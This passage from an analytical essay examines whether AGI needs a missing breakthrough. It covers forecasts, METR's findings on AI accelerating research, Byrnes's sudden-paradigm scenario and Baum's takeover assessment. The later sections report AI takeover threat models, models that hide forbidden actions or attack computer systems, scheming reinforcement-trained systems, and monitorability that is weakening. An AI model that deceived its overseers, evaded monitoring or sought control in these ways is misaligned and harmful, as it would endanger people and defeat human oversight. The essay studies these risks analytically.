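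That could be true if researchers have already found the easy ideas. Alexander replies that fields usually attract more researchers over time, which keeps the gap between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. He therefore regards his formula as an upper bound on the wait. Yarrow Bouchard, the writer who listed six unsolved problems in AI, answers this kind of argument by pointing out that nobody knows how many dollars, researchers or papers it takes to produce a new idea. Bouchard also thinks very little of the investment in AI pays for fundamental research, since most goes on data centres, training runs and products. Bouchard's points are a good reason to doubt that the next advance will come sooner than the formula implies, but a weak reason to expect it later.

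An idea also takes time to become a working product. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and since companies now have enormous data centres, he expects them to scale the next idea much faster. If the delay is L years, the chance of having AGI within t years becomes

(t − L) / (T + t − L)

With T = 9, a two-year delay cuts the chance of AGI within three years from 25% to 10%, but the chance within nine years only from 50% to 44%. A five-year delay rules out AGI within three years and cuts the chance within nine years to 31%.

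Bouchard thinks seven years is almost certainly too short to turn a new idea into AGI. One reader replied that in 2018, few people would have believed that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems seven years later. Developers also now have much better software for running large training jobs, and some of it would be useful for other methods. Bouchard answered that language models had not become AGI in those seven years, so their history suggests that a new paradigm would need longer. Both points are reasonable. Much of today's software and hardware is designed around transformers, and a method that learned from robots or video might also need years of new data collection.

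Alexander has another reason not to expect a long delay. He thinks companies already know of many alternative methods and ignore them only because language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects they would try the alternatives and find one that worked within months. This assumes that the missing idea is already among those alternatives. It also assumes that progress would stop, whereas Ilya Sutskever expects language models to keep improving while something important remains missing. In that case, companies might never be prompted to try other methods.

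### One missing idea or six

So far the calculations assume that a single advance is enough. Bouchard thinks AGI requires solutions to all six problems. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of a solution within nine years, and that success on one makes success on the others no more likely:

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

If six problems each need a separate idea, and each idea has an independent 1/2 chance of being found, the chance of solving all six is 1/64, or less than 2%. If one idea would solve all six, the chance is 1/2. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 32, although both use the same probability of finding any one idea.

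The forecast also depends on whether researchers can work on the problems at the same time. If solutions come at random and each problem has a 50% chance of being solved within nine years of work, researchers working on all six at once would have an even chance of finishing within about 29 years. If they could start each problem only after solving the previous one, they would need about 74 years for the same chance.

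Assuming that the six problems are independent is probably too pessimistic, because they overlap. A system that learned well from little data would probably also generalize better and learn continually more easily. Past advances have often solved several problems together, as GPT-3 did when it replaced many specialised systems. But the transformer, large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning have left all six problems at least partly unsolved, so the next idea may not solve everything that remains.

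### Whether "unpredictable" means "distant"

Bouchard argues that a missing idea could take 2, 20 or 200 years to find, and that waiting is probably the only way to know. This argument is close to David Deutsch's objection to trends without explanations. But Bouchard also puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 10,000.

The two views are hard to reconcile. If nobody can tell whether an idea will take 2 years or 200, nobody can be 99.99% sure that it will take more than six. Bouchard could reply that the low figure comes from the number of problems. If six independent problems each have a 22% chance of being solved by the end of 2032, the chance that all six will be is about 1 in 10,000, so an extremely low estimate doesn't require certainty that any one problem is hard.

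Bouchard's limit of 1 in 10,000 requires near certainty about everything else. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single idea would solve all six problems, and a 22% chance that this idea would turn up in time. That possibility alone adds 0.22 percentage points, or 22 times the limit. Bouchard's demanding definition of AGI, which requires human reliability and the human ability to learn from very few examples, makes a low figure more reasonable. But the definition would have to be almost impossible to meet for the figure to fall below the limit.

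Bouchard also doubts that such numbers mean anything. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth because they can track it, whereas a probability for AGI is a guess. This criticism of Alexander's 25% is fair, but it applies equally to an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses an episode from nuclear physics to illustrate the danger of relying on a breakthrough not to happen. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day and realised that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could multiply and release enormous amounts of energy. Russell concludes that the leading expert's confidence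 meant very little, because someone else found the essential idea within about a day.

But Szilard did not know which element would work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that uranium nuclei could split. The first reactor ran in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Getting from the idea to a weapon took almost twelve years, even with a world war speeding up the final stage. The story is good evidence that an idea can come without warning, but not that its consequences will follow immediately.

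Russell's example is an expert who was too pessimistic, but experts have also made famous errors of optimism. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who predicted in the 1970s that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, had himself dismissed language models as toys until about 2021. He now recommends wide margins of error. He wrote that he would not be surprised if, within five years, language models beat experts at most intellectual work, or if they had only become somewhat better and cheaper.

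Carlini compares confident sceptics to people who say that a taller tower will never reach the Moon. Physics explains why a tower can't, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Carlini still suspects that some limit exists. He suggests that anyone who believes in such a limit should name in advance something they think models will never do, and change their mind if a model does it.

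If nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, it makes sense to spread the probability over many dates, including early ones. Unpredictability alone therefore can't support Premise 3. A sceptic who argues that AGI is distant needs a positive reason to expect a long wait, such as several independent problems to solve or a long delay between idea and use.

### Fusion and the Manhattan Project

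Another possible reason is that science is slower than engineering. In an online discussion of whether reinforcement learning had become too inefficient to scale, one participant contrasted fusion power with the Manhattan Project. Fusion seemed stuck on a scientific problem, because decades of effort had not produced a good way to control a gas hotter than the Sun. The builders of the atomic bomb already knew that uranium could split, and their problem was engineering. They had enough money to try several ways of producing bomb material at once. The participant thought AI looked more like the Manhattan Project, so large incentives should produce a solution.

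Bouchard replied that there is no clear line between science and engineering, and that some scientific problems are much easier than some engineering ones. For example, finding a new planet around another star is science, and astronomers do it regularly, but building a settlement on Mars is mostly engineering and would be far harder.

The two historical cases don't fit their labels very well either. Physicists understood the basic fusion reaction by the 1930s, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Much of the difficulty since then has been building a machine that can contain the hot gas and produce electricity at a reasonable price, which is at least partly an engineering problem. But the Manhattan Project needed new science. Chemists didn't identify plutonium until 1941.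 Three years later, physicists found that plutonium from reactors split spontaneously too often for the planned bomb design, and they had to switch to a much more difficult one.

The speed of testing explains more of the difference. A large fusion experiment can take decades to build, while an AI researcher can try an idea on a small network in a few hours. This gives AI a great advantage over fusion, whether the remaining problem is one of science or engineering. But small, quick tests are less useful for ideas like the transformer, whose benefits appear mainly at large scale.

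### Whether AI can find the next idea

AI could shorten the wait for a breakthrough by doing some of the research. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much this was already happening. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers.

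METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is an index of many benchmarks that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

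METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important:

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

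With the same compute, doubling this rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates a speed-up of roughly ten. She calls this figure very uncertain. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Anthropic's employees have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. Kwa (2026), also at METR, gives a more cautious estimate. He starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculates that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

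The 80% may be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In the article's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs quadruple, labour multiplies progress by 2.1 and compute by 1.9, so compute accounts for almost half of the gain. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still indirectly caused part of the extra progress, but the company could not have achieved that part without more chips.

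The acceleration surprised even people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI.) METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

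None of this shows that AI can find an idea as important as the transformer. Researchers can make models improve twice as fast by cleaning data, tuning training and fixing bugs more quickly. Finding a new paradigm also requires deciding which problem is worth solving and which unproven idea deserves a large experiment. Three studies from August to October 2026 tested parts of this ability.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, a model or a human expert decided what to try next, and the same coding agent ran the experiments on one graphics processor. The score was the compute the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it typically needed less than half as much compute as the expert, though the 95% interval was wide (1.15 to 4.37). The best models'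 scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had improved at a slow, steady pace since 2023.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, testing methods and sharing their results. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which human researchers proposed ideas.

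The agents had an advantage in this contest. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also found that the range of methods the agents explored did not widen as their scores rose, and if anything narrowed slightly. The agents succeeded by trying many variations and keeping what worked, which is useful but not what people usually mean by a new paradigm.

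Models do worse when there is no score to improve. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models to pick the better one in each pair. The correct answer was the proposal that experienced researchers had preferred after discussion. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing.

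TASTE is a small test, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The answers are also opinions, since nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed. Some of the researchers who disagreed had misread a proposal. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different research questions. Still, the contrast with TasteVal fits the view that AI is already good at research with a clear measure of success and much weaker at choosing what to work on.

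A new learning method is somewhere in between. Companies can measure whether it works, so AI could in principle test thousands of candidates. But small tests could miss the right one, so someone would still have to decide which candidates to test in large experiments.

### An illustrative forecast

The different considerations can be combined by giving a weight to each view of what is missing. The numbers below are made up to show how the calculation works, and the forecast is for AGI within nine years, or by the end of 2035:

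- There is a 30% chance that AGI needs no new breakthrough. If so, the chance of having it in nine years is 70%.
- There is a 40% chance that it needs one idea as important as the transformer. With T = 9 and a two-year delay between idea and use, the chance is 7/16, or 44%.
- There is a 30% chance that it needs six independent ideas. The chance is then (7/16)⁶, or 0.7%.

The overall chance is

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.39

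The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Range | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for no, one and six missing ideas | From 10%, 20% and 70% to 60%, 30% and 10% | 16% to 55% |
| Years since the last comparable advance | From 16 to 2 | 33% to 59% |
| Chance of AGI if nothing is missing | From 40% to 90% | 30% to 45% |
| Delay between idea and use | From five years to none | 33% to 41% |
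| Effect of AI on the search for ideas | From none to twice as fast | 39% to 47% |

The number of missing ideas affects the forecast most. The starting date has the second-largest effect, but mainly because the range of dates allows for the view that reasoning models were as big an advance as the transformer, which few sceptics accept. Moving the date from 2017 back to 2010 lowers the forecast by only about six percentage points. Most of the disagreement about premise 3 therefore comes from disagreement about premise 2, especially about whether one idea could fill several gaps at once.

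Even the sceptical weights in the first row give a 16% chance. Almost all of that comes from the 30% chance that AGI needs fewer than six missing ideas. The six-idea case, which this sceptic considers most likely, adds only half a percentage point. A sceptic's forecast will be close to zero only if they are almost certain that several separate breakthroughs are missing.

### What forecasters expect

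Published forecasts vary about as much as this exercise suggests. Demis Hassabis most recently forecast AGI in two or three years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, gives a median of three years, based on time horizons that had been growing about tenfold a year. Its forecast already allows for slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' compute. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said a system that learns as well as a person might be 5 to 20 years away. His lower figure is close to what some believers in scaling expect, although he disagrees with them about the method.

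Forecasts based on models of AI research depend strongly on how much AI speeds up that research. For example, the AI Futures Model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028 when Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal results into it. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the recent trend will continue and that their eight tasks represent research at the leading companies. Cotra finds that a similarly naive extrapolation of METR's result, with the acceleration compounding, implies superintelligence within a year.

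Larger surveys of researchers have given later dates, but the answers depend on the wording. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be so much later. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. The 2023 survey came before reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

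Official advice also reflects this lack of agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030. METR's findings nine months later are evidence for acceleration, at least on well-specified tasks at one company. They do not rule out a later slowdown, which could come if chips or electricity run short, or if the remaining problems need an idea that faster experiments don't supply.

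## How a missing breakthrough changes the risk

Even an exact date for general AI would not tell anyone how dangerous it will be. The sceptical argument and its mirror both go straight from a date to a level of risk, and leave out how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe once dangerous AI exists. The risk by a given date is the product of two probabilities:

risk = chance that dangerous AI arrives by the date × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

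Dangerous AI here means AI that could kill most people or permanently take control from them, whether or not anyone would call it AGI.

Suppose a believer in language models and a sceptic each estimate the risk by the end of 2035. These numbers are only illustrative:

- The believer puts the chance of arrival at 60% and the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 10%. The risk is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.
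- The sceptic thinks a breakthrough is missing, and puts the chance of arrival at 30% but the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 20%. The risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

Both get 6%, and they may agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. They could both think that AI built from language models would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe and AI built on a new paradigm a 20% chance, and disagree only about which kind is coming.

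A sceptic can conclude that the risk is low if the chance that advanced AI arrives is small enough. If that chance is 2%, the risk is only 2% even if advanced AI would be certain to cause a catastrophe. But to justify a figure that low, the sceptic must be nearly certain that several separate breakthroughs are missing. Sceptics who think the chance is higher need a reason to believe that a new paradigm would be no more dangerous than language models.

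Stopping the calculation at 2035 also favours the sceptic, because it leaves out the risk that a delay moves to later years. If the sceptic thinks dangerous AI has a 90% chance of arriving eventually, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the total risk is 18%. A delay reduces that figure only if people use the time well. If twenty more years of preparation cut the chance of catastrophe to 5%, the total would fall to 4.5%. Safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement and climate change.

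### Whether a new paradigm would arrive more suddenly

Byrnes doubts that language models will become general AI, but this makes him more worried, not less. He expects a different kind of AI, closer to the way a brain learns, probably within 5 to 25 years. His argument for a sudden arrival goes roughly as follows:

1. The human brain proves that a much better learning method exists. Its design has to fit into about 25,000 genes, which also describe the rest of the body, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets.
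2. The method would need little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics processor could run a system at human level and even train it, with about a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-4.
3. Most of the research would come before the system did anything impressive. A language model gets useful quickly by imitating human text. A system that started from nothing would have to work its way up to human understanding, and a method good enough to get that far would probably take it further.
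4. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would therefore take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two years on the calendar.

If he is right, there would be little warning or time for testing. Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so governments that watched only the largest data centres would miss most of these groups.

A researcher who replied to Byrnes expects a slower change, because new methods usually work badly before they work well, and companies would combine early versions with language models to get something useful sooner. A simple method can also take a long time to find. An explanation of the core of modern language models would fit in about 30 pages, but developing that core took years of research. The first versions of a brain-like system might use a thousand times as much compute as a brain, in which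 case the largest companies would have them long before anyone could train one on a gaming computer.

Byrnes compares his scenario to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and soon passed the best human players. His critic answers that computers as a whole took many years to get through the human range in both games. For programs that teach themselves Go, the critic estimates that ten times as much compute adds 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human is a climb of about 5.5 standard deviations, which the critic thinks would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, the critic expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same climb would take

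10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much compute

and that could take years to build.

They also disagree about whether imitation would help. The critic thinks developers could train a brain-like system partly on human text, as they do language models, which would make it useful earlier and make its progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks this would interfere with the system's learning, just as a person would learn less if she automatically repeated what others said in the same situation without noticing that she hadn't understood it.

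Another reader argued that a partial copy of the brain's learning method should be useful, because evolution works in small steps and each part must have been useful when it appeared. But engineers who copy the finished method part by part may find that nothing works until they add the last one.

The history of the transformer is evidence for a gradual rise. Its advantage grew with compute, so a company with large data centres gained far more from it than a small group could. But this is only one case, and another method could behave differently. AI Impacts found a few technologies that jumped a century or more ahead of their trend. Byrnes's view is also hard to refute because he keeps his main reasons for doubting language models private, in case they help someone build the alternative. But even his critic expects a change that would be very fast for governments, taking six months to a few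 years, with some chance of about a decade.

A sudden arrival would be less of a problem if the new AI were safe by default, but Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that without another conceptual breakthrough, it would scheme against people and not care whether they lived or died. Language models pick up much of their behaviour by imitating people, whereas a system that learned mainly by reinforcement would do whatever its training had rewarded, which could include lying. On this view, two breakthroughs are missing, one for ability and one for safety, and researchers may make the one for ability first.

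In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will likely be ruthless, while accepting that people and today's language models look like evidence against this. A commenter complained that nobody can check the threat he describes because it does not exist. This is a fair reason to be unsure of Byrnes's conclusion. But anyone who thinks general AI will be nothing like a language model can't take much comfort from how well language models behave.

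Byrnes's view also affects which policies would help. In 2023 he thought that if general AI needs a new paradigm, a pause in training very large models would probably be counterproductive, because some researchers would turn from scaling to new ideas. Others replied that language models speed up all AI research, including the search for a new paradigm, so a pause would slow that search too. At the time, Byrnes compared the models' usefulness to that of ordinary programming tools. The case that a pause would slow the search is stronger now, since METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

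### Engineering without understanding

Paul Christiano's idea of prosaic AGI is the opposite case, in which no breakthrough is missing. In 2016 he gave it more than a 10% chance. He worried that people could build it without knowing how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue what they want. Since building it would involve no new idea about intelligence, they might not learn anything from the work that made alignment easier.

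Christiano illustrated the problem using the example of automated companies trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. While such companies are weak, ordinary laws can control them, and their shareholders benefit. For more powerful ones, influencing governments or extorting people might be more profitable than making cheaper products. Developers could train a system to increase a measurable quantity, such as profit, but not to do what the shareholders actually wanted.

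Part of the answer came from work on this problem, not from making models larger. In 2017 Christiano and others published the method of training from human feedback that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. The method works even when nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but a model can also win people's approval by misleading them. Reasoning models bring back some of the original difficulty, since much of their training rewards only results that a program can check.

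Some people who expect AGI to come from language models have become more hopeful. *How hard a problem is alignment? My opinionated answer* (2026) revises a five-year-old estimate of the risk downward, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. It still estimates that only 10% to 20% of the work is done and expresses doubt that researchers will finish in time. In the two-factor calculation, this view combines a high chance of arrival with a falling chance of catastrophe.

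Engineers have often made machines safe by trial and error. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, compares the easier versions of the alignment problem to building a steam engine. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that people would probably still die unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously.

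The history of boilers supports both of them. Steam boilers exploded for well over a century. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state wrote detailed boiler rules within a few years. Engineers could learn from such disasters because each one left almost everyone else alive. Trial and error is reasonable for AI failures of that size, but not for one that kills everyone.

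Boilers also show what theory adds to safety. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is approximately

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

A boiler with a radius of 0.5 metres and a wall 0.01 metres thick has a stress of 50 million pascals in its wall when the pressure inside is 1 million pascals (about ten atmospheres). If the steel breaks at 400 million pascals, the boiler has a safety margin of eight. An engineer can calculate this before anyone lights the fire, and can make the wall thicker if the margin is too small.

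Nobody can calculate a safety margin for a language model, so developers have to rely on tests. If a model behaves badly in a fraction f of conversations, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.03%, that chance is about 5%. So 10,000 tests without a failure can rule out failure rates above 0.03% with about 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A rate of 0.03% would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, and some models can distinguish the two. A theory that covered untested situations would help most here.

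At a given level of ability, AI systems are riskier when their builders don't understand them, but a theory that improves understanding can also increase ability. µP, the method for choosing a learning rate, makes large models cheaper to train but does not make them more honest. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says that much alignment research, though meant for safety, can also increase ability. Whether an explanatory breakthrough would reduce the risk therefore depends on what it explains. A theory of what goals networks acquire would do more to make AI safe than a theory of how they learn, which might bring dangerous AI sooner.

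### Whether today's safety work carries over

Yarrow Bouchard doubts that research on language models will help make a different kind of AI safe. Engineers who studied airships a century ago to make air travel safer would have learned a lot about hydrogen and helium, but none of it would help passengers on a modern airliner. If general AI comes from a new paradigm, much of today's safety work could become useless in the same way.

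Some safety research would probably become less useful if a breakthrough led to very different AI systems. For example, researchers who map the features of one network can't expect to find the same features in a very different one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI, for example by reading the reasoning that models write out, are already weakening, some faster than expected.

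Some of the work on airships was also useful for aeroplanes. The engineer Barnes Wallis worked on the structure of the British airship R100, and later applied what he had learned about light frames to the Wellington bomber. Wind tunnels, accident inquiries and the habit of testing materials were as useful for aeroplanes as for airships. In AI, the equivalents include blind tests, outside evaluators, secure computers and checks that an explanation of a network is correct. None of these depends on predicting the next token, so people who have practised them on language models could apply them to a new system sooner.

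Christiano had other reasons for working on known techniques, even though he was far from sure that they would lead to AGI:

- Whatever people eventually build will probably use some of the same techniques, so it will have some of the same problems.
- Researchers can experiment on systems that exist.
- Work on alignment is more valuable if powerful AI comes early, because there is less time to do it later. He guessed that an hour of work is ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years.

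The guess about timing makes a large difference. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10% chance that known techniques will produce powerful AI early, and a 90% chance that a new technique will produce it later. If preparing for the early case is ten times as important, the weighted values are 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the early case and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the later one. The sceptic should then value preparation for the early case slightly more, despite thinking it unlikely.

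Christiano also gave an upper limit on how much researchers gain by waiting for details of the design. If the most likely design has probability p, they can bet on it now, and knowing the right design in advance would make them at most 1/p times as productive. If p is 25%, the limit is four. But the limit is only useful if someone can name a likely design, and Bouchard thinks AGI will need ideas that nobody can anticipate. If the best guess has a 1% chance of being right, the limit is 100, and waiting looks much more attractive.

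Bouchard also argues that nobody knows whether working on safety just in case is the cautious choice, because the first AGIs might be harmless if left alone and a technique from today's research might make them dangerous. This is possible, but it is a better argument for testing techniques on a new system before relying on them than for not developing any.

Some safety plans depend on progress being gradual. Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, has based its approach partly on the assumption that general ability won't make large sudden jumps. If that is right, researchers can adapt their methods gradually as systems change. A missing breakthrough that caused such a jump would threaten this plan more than it would threaten the individual techniques, because researchers would have less time to find out which techniques still worked.

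Work on language models could matter even if their successors are completely different, because AI systems that do research may discover the new paradigm themselves. People would then only need to make those systems trustworthy enough to hand the later problems over to them. One safety researcher thinks that careful use of current methods could reduce the risk from such a handover to perhaps 25%, and possibly well below that. Another replies that AI could produce safety research that looks good but fails when the paradigm changes, and that people who don't understand the problem wouldn't notice. Models judge safety proposals poorly but do well on tasks with a clear score, which gives some support to this worry.

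Suppose language models have a 30% chance of leading to general AI, and a fifth of today's safety work would still be useful if they don't. The work then keeps 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 of its value on average, or 0.2 if a new paradigm is certain to be needed. Bouchard's airship argument greatly reduces the value of current safety research, but reduces it to zero only if none of the work carries over. The argument also doesn't lower the risk, because catastrophe becomes more likely after general AI arrives if existing safety methods don't work on it.

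### Harms that need no general AI

Some serious harms don't require the missing breakthrough. In June 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. Its makers didn't need AI, but a language model that makes such attacks cheaper, or lets less skilled people carry them out, is dangerous even if it can never learn to run a company.

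*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) already described research in which people used language models to look for weaknesses in computer systems, wipe data and collect passwords, and other research in which models provided information about making chemical weapons. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems, so better models don't automatically favour attackers. Which side gains depends on who gets access to the models first and how quickly people install the repairs.

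Unreliability, one of the sceptics' main complaints about language models, is also less of an obstacle to an attacker than to an employer. An employer may need an agent that almost never makes a mistake. An attacker can often try again. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each of 100 unrelated targets, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and with 500 targets it is over 99%. A model that is far too unreliable to replace an office worker could still do a lot of damage.

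Nielsen thinks the focus on AI escaping human control has led people to dismiss the danger too easily, because many find such an escape implausible and conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the main danger is that superintelligence would give power to whoever used it and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. He is writing about superintelligence, but the same applies on a smaller scale to AI that is very good at one dangerous thing. For biological weapons or hacking, the important breakthrough is a jump in capability in that field, which could come from ordinary engineering.

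None of this refutes line 4 of the sceptical argument, which is only about general AI. But people often shorten that line to "the risk from AI is low", and the shorter version doesn't follow.

### A takeover assessment from 2024

Baum's main subject was whether language models could take over the world and kill everyone. He compared the abilities that a takeover might require with those that models had in mid-2024, and summarised the risk from a given system as

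R = P_T × P_K

where P_T is the chance that it could take over and P_K is the chance that it would then do so and cause a catastrophe. P_T depends on six abilities and P_K on the system's goals. The formula resembles the calculation at the start of this section, but it applies to a particular system and not to everything that might arrive by a certain date.

Baum considered both a sudden takeover by one system and a gradual one, in which people let many systems run more and more of the economy until nobody can switch them off. Byrnes describes a sudden takeover. A gradual one would not need a new paradigm or even a sharp rise in ability, so expecting steady progress is no reason to dismiss it.

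| Characteristic | Baum's assessment in 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | Possible in narrow areas, while people did most of the research | AI speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, but is weaker at choosing what to study |
| Planning | Poor, even on simple tasks | Agents plan and carry out tasks that take hours |
| Manipulating people | Some skill at deception, mostly in games and tests | Some models have tried to hide forbidden actions |
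| Hacking | Useful as a tool, but not known to act independently | Some models have attacked real computer systems |
| Developing technology | A tool for human scientists | Agents have produced major mathematical proofs, which is still far from building weapons |
| Economic productivity | Helpful, but hard to make profitable | Agents do much more, although everyday office work remains harder than benchmarks |
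| Dangerous goals | Unclear | Still unclear |

In 2024 Baum concluded that the AI models of the time fell far short of the abilities needed for a takeover, most importantly in planning. In one of his examples, GPT-4 was asked for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". It gave "We need both to survive", which is nonsense in reverse. Baum did not rule out a takeover, because models might have abilities nobody had noticed, might be hiding abilities, or might need less than he supposed.

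His evidence on planning and hacking is out of date. He said he would be much more concerned if language models did most of the leading research on language models, and METR's findings suggest that AI is moving in that direction. On goals, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that alignment "is not solved". It also mentions recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own tests.

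These changes don't show that today's models could take over. Breaking into a few computers is much easier than defeating everyone who would try to stop a takeover, and nobody knows how much of each ability a takeover would require. But people who are confident that models can't take over can no longer point to a lack of basic abilities, as they could in 2024. They now have to argue that the existing abilities are too weak, or that people would stop a system in time.

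A model's goals and its ability to take over are also related. Baum considered the hopeful possibility that language models only recognise patterns in text and have no notion of a world they could take over. In that case they would have no dangerous goals, but would probably also be unable to take over. A model that understood the world well enough to take over might also have dangerous goals. Estimating P_K from weak models and P_T from strong ones could therefore give a total that is much too low.

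Baum was sceptical about language models because he thought deep learning probably had fundamental limits. He still considered the chance of future models causing a catastrophe too large to ignore, because experts disagreed about those limits and models had surprised people before. He also pointed out that other software in a larger system might supply the abilities a language model lacked. Gary Marcus's preferred hybrid could remove limits on both the usefulness and the danger of AI.

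He advised watching for increases in the seven characteristics and preparing stronger measures in advance, possibly including a halt to research, since it might be too late to act after a takeover. He did not say how large an increase should trigger the stronger measures.

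## How laws and company policies define a leap in capability

Lawmakers and companies have to define what should trigger stronger measures more exactly than Baum does, because someone must be able to check whether a rule applies. Nobody can check for a "breakthrough", so they use something measurable instead, such as training compute, a test score, the speed of research or a model's loss. Each of these choices depends on a disputed assumption about where progress comes from. A limit on compute, for example, is based on the assumption that dangerous abilities come mainly from scale.

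### Compute thresholds

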